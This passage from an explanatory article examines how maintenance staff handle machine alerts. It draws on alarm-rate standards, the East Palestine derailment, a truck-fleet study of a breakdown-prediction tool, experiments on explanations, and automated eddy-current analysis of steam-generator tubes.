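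Boeing also changes the logic and frequency of alerts to reduce clutter and suit customers' preferences. That is sensible for most comfort and punctuality problems. In a helicopter monitoring tool, however, raising a threshold is a safety decision, and complaints about false alarms are not enough to justify it. Whoever approves the change should first test the new threshold on past failures to see which it would have missed.

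An alert eventually becomes obsolete, whether because it never reaches its required performance, the manufacturer redesigns the part, or better monitoring replaces it. Sindewald and colleagues warn that keeping obsolete alerts leads to fatigue and distrust among users. They recommend that a review board decide whether to retire an alert and record the reasons, so that a later team does not rebuild an alert that failed.

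Boeing has been retiring the old seal alerts for years because so many 737 MAX valves needed modification. Airlines now want alerts for the redesigned valve too, but its failures follow a less clear pattern, and the supplier is making more data available to help find one. Boeing's process looks sound, but the paper gives no figures to show that it reduces failures or false alarms, leaving those to future work.

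### How many alarms an operator can handle

An airline can often leave an alert until the morning, but control room operators at a refinery or power station may have minutes to respond. Their industries have developed guidance on how many alarms one person can handle. Most of this guidance concerns fixed limits on temperature, pressure and flow.

According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the July 1994 explosion.

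The usual numerical targets come from international standards and from EEMUA 191, an industry guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them for chemical engineers:

- In steady operation, about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console is the target. More than two is poor.
- The busiest ten minutes should bring no more than ten alarms.
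- An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. It would leave no spare time if the operator did nothing else during those ten minutes. In practice, an operator can do other work while waiting, for example, for a tank to cool, but the target is still closer to the limit of what a person can do than to a comfortable workload.

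The evidence for alarm-rate targets is weaker than their wide use suggests. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over a long period, but adds that more human-factors research is needed to validate such targets. Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that good alarms depend on the right choices, not on a specific number. Six alarms an hour would meet the target even if none of them told the operator anything useful.

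Many plants exceed the targets by so much that the exact target hardly matters. Chemical Engineering reports that in poorly performing systems the peak often exceeds 250 alarms in ten minutes. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%, to about seven alarms every ten minutes. That was still well above the target. Fixing the nine alarms that caused most of the activity might have achieved more than a broad clear-out.

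A maintenance office would need to adjust these targets, as the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries must. It can still use the same reasoning, which is to multiply the number of alerts by the time each one takes and compare the result with the hours available. Two technicians working 40 hours each could just manage the 70 hours of the low threshold in the earlier example, but a bad week would overwhelm them. An operator should plan for the bad week or decide in advance which alerts can wait.

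Remote monitoring adds further problems because one person may watch many sites and be unable to check any of them in person. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, published in December 2024, added material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

### What frequent false alarms do to people

Most guidance assumes that people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, a tendency often called the cry-wolf effect. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms in normal running will stop believing them and develop habits of ignoring them. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports the same worry among airlines' maintenance contractors. Ignoring alerts is not necessarily careless, because at the low threshold in the earlier example, a technician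 who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time.

Staff may leave an alert unanswered because they don't believe it or because they don't have time for it, and the remedies differ. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, describes an experiment that partly separated these causes. Participants had to detect target alarms, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of all alarms. The alarms appeared at intervals of one, four or eight seconds. Detection depended on how quickly the alarms appeared but not on the share that were targets.

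On this evidence, time pressure is a more immediate danger than false alarms, and a technician with enough time may cope with a list in which 96% of the alerts are false. The study concludes that designers should define alarms better at the start and present them better, and warns that filters which hold back alarms can deprive operators of information. A maintenance team could apply this by collecting non-urgent alerts in a ranked list instead of interrupting someone with each one.

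However, the experiment is only weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect. All three shares of correct alerts were low, so it cannot show what would happen if 26% or 80% of alerts were right. Spotting a target alarm on a screen also takes much less effort than opening an engine cowling for the fifth time after four false alarms, and a short test does not show what a technician will do after a year of false alarms.

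HPOG says that operators facing as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list to reduce stress. It also cites the Longford gas plant in Australia, where operators normally received 300 to 400 alarms a day but received 8,500 during one incident, or 12 a minute. At that rate the list was useless, regardless of how many alarms were correct.

An employer can investigate what is happening in its own hangar by recording how long each alert waits before someone opens it and how many alerts staff close without a physical check. If the rate of unchecked closures is the same in quiet and busy weeks, the cause is more likely to be that staff don't believe the alerts than that they lack time.

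### The East Palestine derailment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars came off the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and the evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days. The railroad's infrared detectors along the line measured bearing temperatures and used fixed rules rather than a learned model.

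The US Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, described the alert criteria in its July 2024 accident report. A bearing more than 200°F hotter than the surrounding air triggered an "absolute" alert, which went by radio to the train crew and electronically to a monitoring desk. Non-critical alerts, which went only to the desk, covered bearings 170°F to 200°F hotter than the air, bearings 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and bearings whose temperature had risen suddenly or was trending upwards.

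A sound bearing usually runs 20°F to 25°F above the air temperature. Over about five hours, nine detectors recorded the failing bearing at 21°F to 44°F above air temperature. The tenth, at Salem, recorded it at 103°F above air temperature at 8:13 pm. A nearby security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing, but the railroad had no access to the footage at the time. The detector's reading was too low for an absolute alert, so the system sent a non-critical spike alert to the desk.

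The only analyst on duty there was working a 12-hour shift from home and covering Norfolk Southern's whole network. At 8:13 pm the analyst was dealing with absolute alerts on three other trains and did not notice the message from Salem. The analyst had no formal meal or toilet breaks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), which covered the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent accident investigator.

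The next detector was about 19 miles away, at East Palestine. At about 8:52 pm it measured 253°F and triggered an absolute alert. The crew heard the alert at 8:53, when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. The train derailed about a minute later.

The analyst's overload does not fully explain the accident, because the analyst could have read the Salem alert at once and followed the procedure correctly without stopping the train. Accounts of that procedure differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that under the railroad's rules a single elevated reading would have led to no action. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and e-mail the operations centre, with no deadline. A call might have led the crew to stop and look, but neither account includes a requirement to do so. The railroad required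 an inspection only after a different alert, based on several readings.

A stricter rule requiring the crew to stop and inspect the train after a spike might not have been enough either, because the instruction would still have had to come from an analyst who had not seen the alert. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that both the procedures and the staffing may have contributed. To be fairly confident of stopping the train, Norfolk Southern would have needed to change both, or to send spike alerts straight to the crew.

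A higher reading at Salem could have made up for both weaknesses. A reading more than 200°F above the air temperature would have sent an alert to the crew by radio about 40 minutes before the derailment, whatever the analyst was doing. NTSB investigator Joey Rhine said that the Salem detector "did not reflect the true temperature of the bearing" and should in theory have shown a critical alarm, according to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024). The Federal Railroad Administration found from calibration tests that the detectors were working as designed and did not contribute to the accident. Both findings may be correct, because an infrared sensor can pass its calibration test and still read low if the part of the bearing it faces is cooler than the part on fire.

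That possibility is a reason to set the limit well below the temperature at which a bearing becomes dangerous. A radio alert at 100°F would have caught this bearing, but it would also have stopped other trains, some of them with sound bearings. The accident report does not give the number of spike alerts the desk received or how many proved right, so nobody can work out how many needless stops the lower limit would cause. A railroad could start with trains carrying hazardous materials, where missing a failing bearing does the most harm.

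The railroad took no readings between Salem and East Palestine, so no threshold could have helped on that stretch. The bearing became 150°F hotter in the 39 minutes the train took to cover it. Detectors placed closer together would have given the crew a better chance, even with the old thresholds.

Norfolk Southern has since put two people on the desk, and in June 2024 it was trying to add a third. The railroad chose its own alert thresholds, since the Federal Railroad Administration does not regulate trackside detectors. After another Norfolk Southern derailment, at New Castle, Pennsylvania, the NTSB found a miswired detector and further problems with the desk's procedures. It also found no federal rules on how railroads should test and maintain the detectors, set their alert limits or train the staff who use them.

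## Deciding whether to act on an alert

Someone who receives an alert and has time to deal with it must work out whether the machine is faulty and how urgently to act. In a power station, the alert might concern a circulating water pump, which pushes cooling water through the condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. Debris can clog the waterbox, the chamber through which the cooling water enters the condenser. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software from Idaho National Laboratory that uses machine-learning models to diagnose this fouling at two American nuclear sites.

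### From alert to decision

An engineer who receives such an alert should check the sensor first. If a reading jumps from normal to extreme between two samples, or stays at exactly the same value for hours, the measurement may be wrong. Walker and colleagues expect that people will still have to verify the data feeding the models, even if software helps to find anomalies. Finding a bad sensor does not show that the machine is sound, so an engineer who tightens a loose connector on a pump still needs a new reading before closing the alert.

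The engineer next checks the trend by comparing the reading with the pump's own history and with sister pumps doing the same job. If bearing temperatures have risen on every pump, the cause may be a hot day, but if only one has risen, that pump needs attention. Sister pumps of the same age can also wear out together, so similar readings do not prove that all of them are healthy. When the laboratory's researchers showed the software to nuclear plant staff, several of the staff asked for the display to include the normal range.

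Recent maintenance and changes in operation can also explain an alert. A sudden drop in motor current may mean that an operator switched the pump off, so the laboratory's display links the trends to the operating log. In a study of truck maintenance, *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) suspected that technicians were setting off fault codes by disconnecting a truck's data transmitter during repairs. But a pump that begins to vibrate the day after a bearing change deserves more suspicion, because the mechanic may have fitted the bearing badly.

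The engineer should then look for independent evidence. Suppose a tool flags a helicopter gearbox bearing, and 26% of its alerts are right, as at the high threshold in the earlier example. A technician takes an oil sample. Assume that such samples contain metal particles in 80% of gearboxes with a damaged bearing and 5% of sound ones. The technician can update the odds of a fault, meaning the chance that the bearing is faulty divided by the chance that it is sound:

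odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if faulty / chance of this result if sound)

The odds of a damaged bearing start at 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Finding metal in the oil multiplies them by 16, which raises the probability of damage to about 85%. A clean sample multiplies them by about 0.21, which still leaves a 7% chance of damage. That risk might be acceptable for a cabin fan, but not for a gearbox. The calculation assumes that the oil test and the alert go wrong for different reasons. A second vibration score from the same loose sensor would add almost no evidence.

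After these checks, the technician can choose one of four responses.

| Decision | When it is suitable | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The evidence agrees, or the repair is cheap and waiting is risky | The suspected fault, and later what the removed part looked like |
| Inspect | A fault is plausible but its cause or extent is unclear | What the inspection has to rule out |
| Watch | The fault would grow slowly and the readings would show it | The next reading, the limit that ends the wait, and who is responsible |
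| Dismiss | A known cause explains the alert and a fresh reading is normal | The cause and the evidence for it |

Watching is the easiest choice to misuse because an alert can end up dismissed without anyone deciding to dismiss it. Setting a date for the next reading and a limit for action prevents this. A useful entry might read: "Bearing 12°C hotter than sister pumps. New sensor, same reading. Oil clean. Read again Thursday; stop pump if above 85°C." An engineer on the next shift can act on that entry, whereas "no fault found" doesn't show whether anyone looked at the pump.

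Some of the nuclear staff suggested that users should reach their own conclusion before seeing the software's diagnosis. They thought repeated agreement would build trust in the software. This would also expose disagreements worth investigating, which an engineer who read the diagnosis first might not notice. But it takes more time, and anyone responding to an alert already knows that the software has found something. A plant could try the practice on a sample of pumps, some with alerts and some without.

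### How truck technicians responded to alerts

Few studies follow what maintenance staff do with alerts in their ordinary work. Harris and Yellen obtained the records of an American consumer goods manufacturer that runs its own delivery trucks. Several hundred technicians decided when to repair the trucks' engines. In March 2020 the company gave them a machine-learning tool that predicts breakdowns, which the researchers call PredictFix to protect the company's identity.

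A typical technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks, each producing about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes a day. The fault codes come from several thousand fixed rules programmed at the factory, and technicians said a very large share were false alarms. PredictFix analyses the same readings and codes, and raises an alert when a particular failure, such as a cracked cylinder head or an overheating engine, seems likely. Fleet managers labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity. The technicians could already see all the underlying data, so the tool only made it easier to interpret.

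The researchers compared September 2019 to March 2020, before the tool arrived, with March 2021 to November 2022, leaving out the tool's first year. Their data on about 700 trucks covered 4,406 truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week) in the first period and 16,925 in the second. They counted only repairs that technicians chose to make, excluding scheduled maintenance.

In the second period, technicians were 26 percentage points more likely to repair an engine in the week of a high-severity alert than in the week before. Some of those repairs would have happened without the alert, because a good technician notices a hot engine. To estimate how many, the researchers trained another model to reproduce PredictFix's alerts and ran it on data from before the tool existed. In weeks when PredictFix would have raised an alert, technicians had been 8 points more likely to make a repair. The difference,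 18 points, is the estimated effect of the alert. For medium-severity alerts, the effect was about 5 points.

An 18-point increase is large compared with the usual 10.5% weekly chance of a repair, but technicians made a repair in only 36.6% of truck-weeks with a high-severity alert. Some may have missed the alert, and others may have seen it but had a good reason to wait.

The alerts were informative but often wrong. A high-severity alert appeared in 21.4% of the truck-weeks with a breakdown and 2.3% of those without one. Engines broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, so only about one high-severity alert in eight coincided with a breakdown. The share of alerts that pointed to a real fault was probably higher, because some repairs would have prevented the predicted breakdown. Repairing every truck with an alert would still have taken many with healthy engines off the road.

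### Why repair and breakdown rates barely changed

Technicians responded to useful alerts, but the fleet's overall results did not clearly improve. They repaired engines in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool was introduced and 10.5% after. Breakdowns rose from about 1.4% of truck-weeks to 1.7%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The pandemic makes this simple comparison unreliable. Labour and parts for an average repair cost $128 (about 21%) more in the second period. Workshops also had about 12% more open jobs per truck, so a technician who wanted to repair an engine was more likely to find the workshop full. Parts shortages could delay a repair whatever the technician thought of the alert.

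Higher costs alone should have reduced the number of repairs, but costs also became more variable. The researchers estimate that the average cost of a repair, including inconvenience, rose from 9.1% to 11.5% of the cost of a breakdown. The unexplained variation in that figure rose by about 42%. More variation means more weeks when a repair is unusually cheap or convenient. For a truck that a technician thinks has a 1.5% chance of breaking down, a rough calculation with the study's estimates gives a 13% chance of repair under the old costs and 14% under the new ones. The effects of the higher average cost and the greater variation could therefore have almost cancelled each other out.

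The number of repairs also doesn't show whether technicians repaired the right trucks. Ten repairs a week could be to sound engines or failing ones. Harris and Yellen therefore modeled the decision of whether to act on an alert.

### Separating what technicians believed from what repairs cost

In the model, technicians apply the repair rule from the previous section to their own estimate of the breakdown risk, whether or not that estimate is correct.

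A decision to leave an engine alone is hard to interpret on its own. The technician may think the engine is sound, or may think it is failing but have no free workshop bay. The researchers separated these explanations by using the different factors that affect risk and inconvenience. A rising coolant temperature changes the risk of a breakdown, but a queue of other trucks does not. If technicians repair more engines when temperatures rise, the researchers attribute the change to beliefs about risk, and if they repair fewer when the workshop is full, to inconvenience. The full model also accounts for how a repair this week affects the need for one later.

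The researchers measured the quality of the estimated beliefs by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the technician would have rated a truck in a week when it broke down as riskier than another truck in a week when it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC of the technicians' beliefs rose from 0.598 without the tool to 0.704 with it. A model that the researchers trained directly on breakdowns reached 0.779, so the tool closed about 59% of the gap between the technicians and that model.

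The researchers inferred how likely technicians thought a breakdown was from the pattern of repairs, without asking them and almost without using the breakdown records. These inferred beliefs predicted real breakdowns, which is some evidence that the model works. But the researchers had only about a quarter as much data from before the tool as from after it. Estimates from less data are noisier and tend to predict worse, so some of the improvement may reflect better measurement of the technicians' beliefs.

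### Savings from repairs that technicians did not make

To put a value on better predictions, the researchers simulated 500,000 truck-years with the technicians' earlier beliefs and another 500,000 with their later ones, using pre-pandemic costs for both. With the tool, total costs fell by $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, or by $480 if it costs $10,000. These totals include inconvenience, so a fleet would not see all of the saving in its repair bills. At the lower breakdown cost, knowing the true risk, as far as the data could reveal it, would have saved only $43 more, so the tool achieved about 85% of the possible savings.

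All of the savings came from repairs. At the lower breakdown cost, spending on repairs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60, equivalent to roughly one extra breakdown a year for every 83 trucks.

Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of engine failure by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks, which led to expensive repairs of engines that were unlikely to fail. With the tool, these mistakes almost disappeared, and the share of truck-weeks with a wrong decision of any kind fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. A Volvo executive quoted by PYMNTS also thinks many fleets over-maintain their trucks, though Volvo sells services meant to solve that problem.

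The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Technicians know nothing about a truck's risk that is missing from the researchers' data. A driver who mentions a strange noise would break this assumption.
- Their beliefs about risk are correct on average, even if they are wrong about particular trucks.
- The workshop's backlog affects the cost of a repair but not the technician's view of the risk.
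- Every breakdown costs the same.
- A repair resets the engine's condition, so earlier problems do not carry over.

The first assumption seems the weakest, since technicians can hear and smell an engine. The researchers defend it on the grounds that their data are unusually detailed, and they show that the improvement in ranking does not depend on beliefs being correct on average. The dollar figures depend on all of the assumptions and others, including a model of how a truck's condition changes from week to week.

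The estimate has also changed between versions. In June 2023, Yellen estimated in *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics* that 79% of possible savings were achieved. That October, Harris (2023) gave savings of $343 to $686 per truck per year. The January 2024 figures of $240 to $480 are about 30% lower, which suggests they are rough. In July 2025, Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper.

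More recent figures from the trucking industry are less informative. According to Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance*, the carrier Knight-Swift uses predictive tools to prevent up to 15 tows a month. Counting prevented tows requires judging which trucks would otherwise have broken down, the difficulty that led Harris and Yellen to build a model.

### How far the truck study applies to safety-critical work

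The truck study is good evidence that software can help skilled technicians even when they already have the data it uses. Sorting thousands of readings a day is hard for anyone. Aircraft technicians and plant engineers face the same difficulty, and a well-designed alert could help them too.

The financial result applies much less well to safety-critical maintenance. A truck fleet can sensibly accept $60 more in breakdown costs to save $300 on repairs, because a truck with a failed engine is usually towed. A helicopter operator making the same trade would be skipping gearbox inspections and accepting more gearbox failures. A tool could improve average decisions and reduce total costs while making rare disasters more likely.

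Truck engines also fail often enough to study, but the researchers analysed weeks rather than days, partly because breakdowns occurred on fewer than 0.25% of truck-days and would have been too rare to predict well. Critical aircraft parts fail far less often, so an operator could not estimate its technicians' beliefs about gearbox failure in this way, and the technicians would get almost no chance to learn from their mistakes.

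The study excluded scheduled maintenance, so it compared only the repairs that technicians chose to add. It does not show that a fleet could safely cancel a routine inspection just because the software has raised no alert.

### Following alerts and trusting silence

A technician can rely on a tool by acting when it raises an alert or by doing nothing when it does not, and may do one without the other. A mechanic who investigates every alert may never look at a component that has not triggered an alert, while a more sceptical colleague may ignore alerts but still inspect the engine by hand.

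Following a false alert leads to unnecessary work, which costs money and risks damaging a sound machine. An alert can also be right about the problem but wrong about its cause. Suppose a tool identifies an air-conditioning valve as faulty when the real fault is a leaking duct. If a mechanic replaces the valve and signs off the job, the duct will still leak. Testing the system after replacing the valve would expose the mistake.

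Relying on the absence of an alert is harder to notice because there is no message to answer and often no record of a decision. In the truck fleet, 78.6% of breakdowns happened in weeks without a high-severity alert. A technician who waited for one would have missed those breakdowns, although medium-severity alerts gave warning of some of them.

Harris and Yellen conclude that the tool was even more valuable for identifying low-risk trucks than high-risk ones, and suggest that the lack of an alert helped technicians leave sound engines alone. That can be true on average even though the lack of an alert is weak evidence about any single truck. Based on the study's figures, the absence of a high-severity alert lowers the risk of a breakdown that week only from about 1.5% to 1.2%. If a technician has separate evidence that puts the risk at 12%, the absence of such an alert should lower it only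 to about 10%. Ignoring vague worries may save a fleet money, but a technician who hears a knock from the engine should still investigate.

The lack of an alert can also protect the technician from blame. The researchers suggest that a technician who used to make too many repairs out of caution might make fewer with the tool, since having received no alert would give "cover" if the truck broke down. They offer this as an example and did not test it. Less caution might be an improvement for trucks, but an aircraft technician with doubts about a bearing could find it easier to point to the lack of an alert than to argue for grounding the aircraft.

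The absence of an alert may mean that the component is sound, but it may also mean that the score is just below the threshold, the sensor has failed, nobody has downloaded the data, or the component has a fault that the tool was not designed to detect. The software should therefore list the faults it can detect and show the time of the last valid reading, so that a technician can tell a healthy pump from one whose sensor has stopped transmitting.

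Treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well becomes more dangerous when staff visit the machine less often. Walker and colleagues warn that replacing manual inspections with sensors removes the chance to notice unrelated problems. An operator walking to a circulating water pump might see a leaking pipe nearby that none of the pump's sensors could detect. Before a plant cuts its inspection rounds because the monitoring works well, it should find out what else staff discover on them.

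### Whether explanations improve decisions

Developers often show the reasons behind an alert to make it easier to judge. Researchers have produced many ways to explain predictions but have less often tested whether those explanations help maintenance staff decide correctly.

Maintenance staff do say they want explanations. *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) tested a prototype for planning work on underground mining vehicles with nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada. The experts were willing to rely on its predictions if it gave suitable explanations, and they preferred graphs showing the full range of the data. However, the study used a questionnaire about whether people intended to rely on the system, so it does not show whether they could recognise a wrong prediction.

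The nuclear plant staff had similar preferences. At a utility's innovation event, the laboratory's researchers demonstrated their software for two to five minutes and asked up to 24 employees for their views. In 17 of 22 responses about unnecessary information, employees identified none. Some wanted more data, such as vibration or pressure, while others preferred a simple overview with details underneath. A display that includes everything its users ask for could easily become too crowded for a busy shift.

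A more direct test from the University of Toronto found no clear benefit. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a simulated hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The students completed 48 trials with advice presented as coming from a learned model, and the researchers made the advice wrong in eight.

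The researchers compared four displays. The first gave no explanation. The second showed how much weight the software had placed on each sensor feature, such as an average pressure. The third presented the software's reasoning as if-then rules, and the fourth combined the weights and rules. None of the explanations had a statistically significant effect on students' trust, workload or response time, or on whether they judged the component correctly, accepted good advice or rejected bad advice.

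This experiment is a reason not to assume that explanations will improve decisions, but it doesn't prove they are useless. Each student saw only two wrong answers with each display, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in catching errors. The benefit of feature weights for overall accuracy was close to significant. The researchers had also taught the students to calculate the answer themselves from the sensor readings, which left less for an explanation to add. A technician with two minutes to assess an unfamiliar gearbox might benefit more, or might accept a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

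Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite some in which more information improved performance. They also cite one by Adhikari and colleagues in which people performed worst when they received any explanation, even though they felt they understood the system better. Asking technicians whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it works. An employer should also give them past cases in which the software was wrong and count how many errors they catch.

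An explanation is most useful if it suggests something to check. If the explanation is "High risk because of bearing temperature", an engineer can test the temperature sensor and compare the pump with its sister pumps. A ranking of 68 statistical features may describe the software's calculation more completely but give a mechanic nothing to check. The explanation comes from the same data as the prediction, so it can't replace an oil sample or a look inside the machine.

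Making a model easier to explain can also make it less accurate. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes et al.) proposes comparing models by cost as well as predictive accuracy (XAI stands for explainable AI). Suppose an opaque tool detects 90% of faults and staff act on 60% of its correct alerts, so they respond to 54% of faults. With a simpler tool that detects 80%, they would have to act on at least 67.5% of correct alerts to do as well. If the simpler tool also helped them dismiss more false alarms, it could be worth choosing even at a somewhat lower rate.

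### What a confidence figure can tell a technician

Many tools show a number beside the diagnosis. An early version of the nuclear pump software labelled its confidence as "low", but later versions gave a probability. These numbers could help staff decide which alerts to check first. The Toronto experiment can't show whether they do, because every student saw the same kind of probability table, whichever explanation came with it.

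A technician may also need information that a confidence figure doesn't provide. If the software gives a 92% probability that a waterbox is fouled, the technician still needs to know whether the pump can run until the weekend. The nuclear software gives a diagnosis and its probability, but not the estimate of time to failure that two people at the innovation event asked for. A technician who reads 92% as the chance of imminent failure may shut down the pump too early. One who sees 20% could leave it running too long, despite the risk of an unlikely but disastrous fault.

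Severity labels are ambiguous. In the truck fleet, managers assigned one label to each type of alert, so two trucks with the same "high" label could have quite different chances of breaking down. The medium-severity alerts were also much further from the best predictions the data allowed. A statement such as "about a 10% chance of failure in the next seven days" is more useful to a technician, if the figure is accurate.

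Even when the risk figure is accurate, the technician still has to make part of the decision. Harris and Yellen, writing about trucking, point out that PredictFix has no information about the cost of a repair. A truck with a 10% risk may be worth repairing when the workshop is empty but not when the part is unavailable for a month. For a helicopter gearbox, by contrast, a shortage of parts is a reason to keep the aircraft on the ground.

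The nuclear researchers also question whether the diagnosis helps. They expect staff to examine the readings and reach their own conclusion whatever the software shows, and they write that the benefit of showing the diagnosis first "remains an empirical question". They proposed an experiment comparing decisions made with and without the diagnosis. A plant could run a small version using past alerts whose causes engineers have since confirmed, and include some faults that the software missed.

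## Checking inspection results that software has already read

An engineer who doubts an alert about a pump can go and listen to the pump, but someone who doubts a software reading of an inspection often has only the recording to check, because the suspected crack is inside a weld or a tube wall. The value of the check then depends on how much of the recording the person reads, and on whether they read it before or after seeing the software's answer.

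### More data than people can read closely

Ultrasonic inspection sends pulses of sound into a part and records the echoes. Scanning a one-square-metre panel in steps of a millimetre produces a million echo traces. Ten minutes of borescope video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 images. Nearly all of this data shows undamaged metal or composite, so reading it is tedious as well as slow.

Eddy-current testing produces similar volumes of data. Inspectors pass a coil carrying alternating current through a metal tube, which sets up small currents in the tube wall. A crack disturbs those currents and changes the coil's electrical impedance by about one part in a million. Modern instruments detect that change easily, but dents, deposits and the plates that hold the tube in place also change the signal, so an analyst has to tell them apart from cracks.

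Nuclear power stations use this method on steam generators. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in the generator and boils the water around them. The tube walls are the thinnest part of the barrier that contains the reactor's cooling water. In 1999 inspectors collected data from a model steam generator at Argonne National Laboratory for a test by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They took about 15 readings per centimetre at each of four frequencies, according to the NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009). At that rate, a generator with 4,000 tubes, each 20 metres long, would produce readings at about 120 million positions.

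### What the software marks, sizes and discards

Software for reading steam-generator data has been in use since the early 1980s, and the conventional programs apply fixed rules. The NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016) describes Argonne's tests of a widely used one, made by Zetec. The program first locates the support plates and tube ends so that it can apply different rules to each region. It filters out the signal that a support plate normally produces, then picks out any remaining signal above a set voltage. It also checks the signal's phase angle, which indicates how deep a flaw is and whether it began on the inside or the outside of the tube. The program lists the signals that pass these checks, giving each one's position, voltage and a code for the suspected flaw.

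The program discards signals outside its set limits, including some that a person would notice. It reports a possible flaw only above a minimum voltage, a limit that human analysts don't have. In the Argonne tests it left out one clearly visible crack because the phase angle fell outside the permitted range. It also performed poorly on intergranular attack, corrosion that spreads between the grains of the metal and gives irregular signals. The program can also miss a flaw that lies in a gap between two regions, or apply the wrong rules because it has mistaken the position of a support plate. A reviewer who works from the program's list would see no sign of these errors.

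Measurements on the list can be unreliable too. The program measured one flaw near a support plate at 2.6 volts under one set of rules and 4.1 volts under another. It listed another flaw five times, at voltages from 0.5 to 2.0. Someone who saw only one of those entries could easily misjudge the signal's strength.

Published detection rates often come from flaws that are easier to find than real ones. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, cites laboratory tests in which software found 94% of simple artificial defects in ultrasonic data and 99% in eddy-current data. Real defects have more complicated shapes, which can lower the rate. Human analysts in the NRC test also detected machined notches more reliably than cracks of the same depth, at least for flaws that went 40% or more of the way through the wall. A buyer should ask whether the vendor tested its software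 on real cracks or on machined notches.

### Four working orders

An inspection company can have a person read the data before seeing the software's marks, much as some nuclear plant staff suggested for pump diagnoses. Bertović describes an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on breast X-rays that supports this order. Thirty of the X-rays showed cancer. The software marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked the wrong place in 11 and missed it in 9. Readers who saw the marks found fewer of the 20 cancers that the software had mismarked or missed than readers who worked without them. However, having the person read first saves no reading time.

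When software reads the inspection results first, the inspector starts by checking its list of suspected flaws. This is much faster and directs attention to places a tired person might overlook. Developers have designed eddy-current software for spent-fuel canister welds to work this way. The inspector is supposed to check the whole result before signing the report, but under time pressure it is tempting to check only the list. Doing so can remove false alarms, but it won't reveal flaws the software missed.

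Two readers can also work independently, with a third person resolving their differences, though this costs more. Either reader can be a program. This protects against a lapse by one reader, and their disagreements identify difficult signals that deserve another look. It doesn't help with a flaw that both readers miss, because there is no disagreement to resolve.

The cheapest approach is to have the software read everything and people check a sample. That may be reasonable for a part whose failure would do little harm, but a random sample is a poor way to find rare misses in a critical part. If the software has missed a flaw in one of every 1,000 tube sections, a sample of 40 sections has only about a 4% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000 sections. The company would do better to concentrate its checks on places where the software is known to be weak, such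 as dents, and to add seeded faults.

### How analysts read steam-generator tubes

The nuclear industry has long had a primary and a secondary analyst read steam generator inspection data independently, with resolution analysts dealing with their differences. The NRC tested this arrangement in a round robin, in which eleven teams from nuclear companies read the same recordings from a model steam generator at Argonne. Because the recordings were the same, differences between the teams' results came from the analysts. The model had 400 tubes, each made of nine sections about 30 centimetres long, and contained hundreds of cracks along with dents, deposits and imitation support plates.

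The analysts had to pass written and practical exams before they started. If both readers reported a flaw, two resolution analysts reviewed it. If only one reader reported it, the resolution analysts decided, and an independent analyst made the final decision if they disagreed. If neither reader reported a flaw, the section received no further analysis. The independent analyst also looked for missed flaws in a sample of 40 sections, about 1% of the total.

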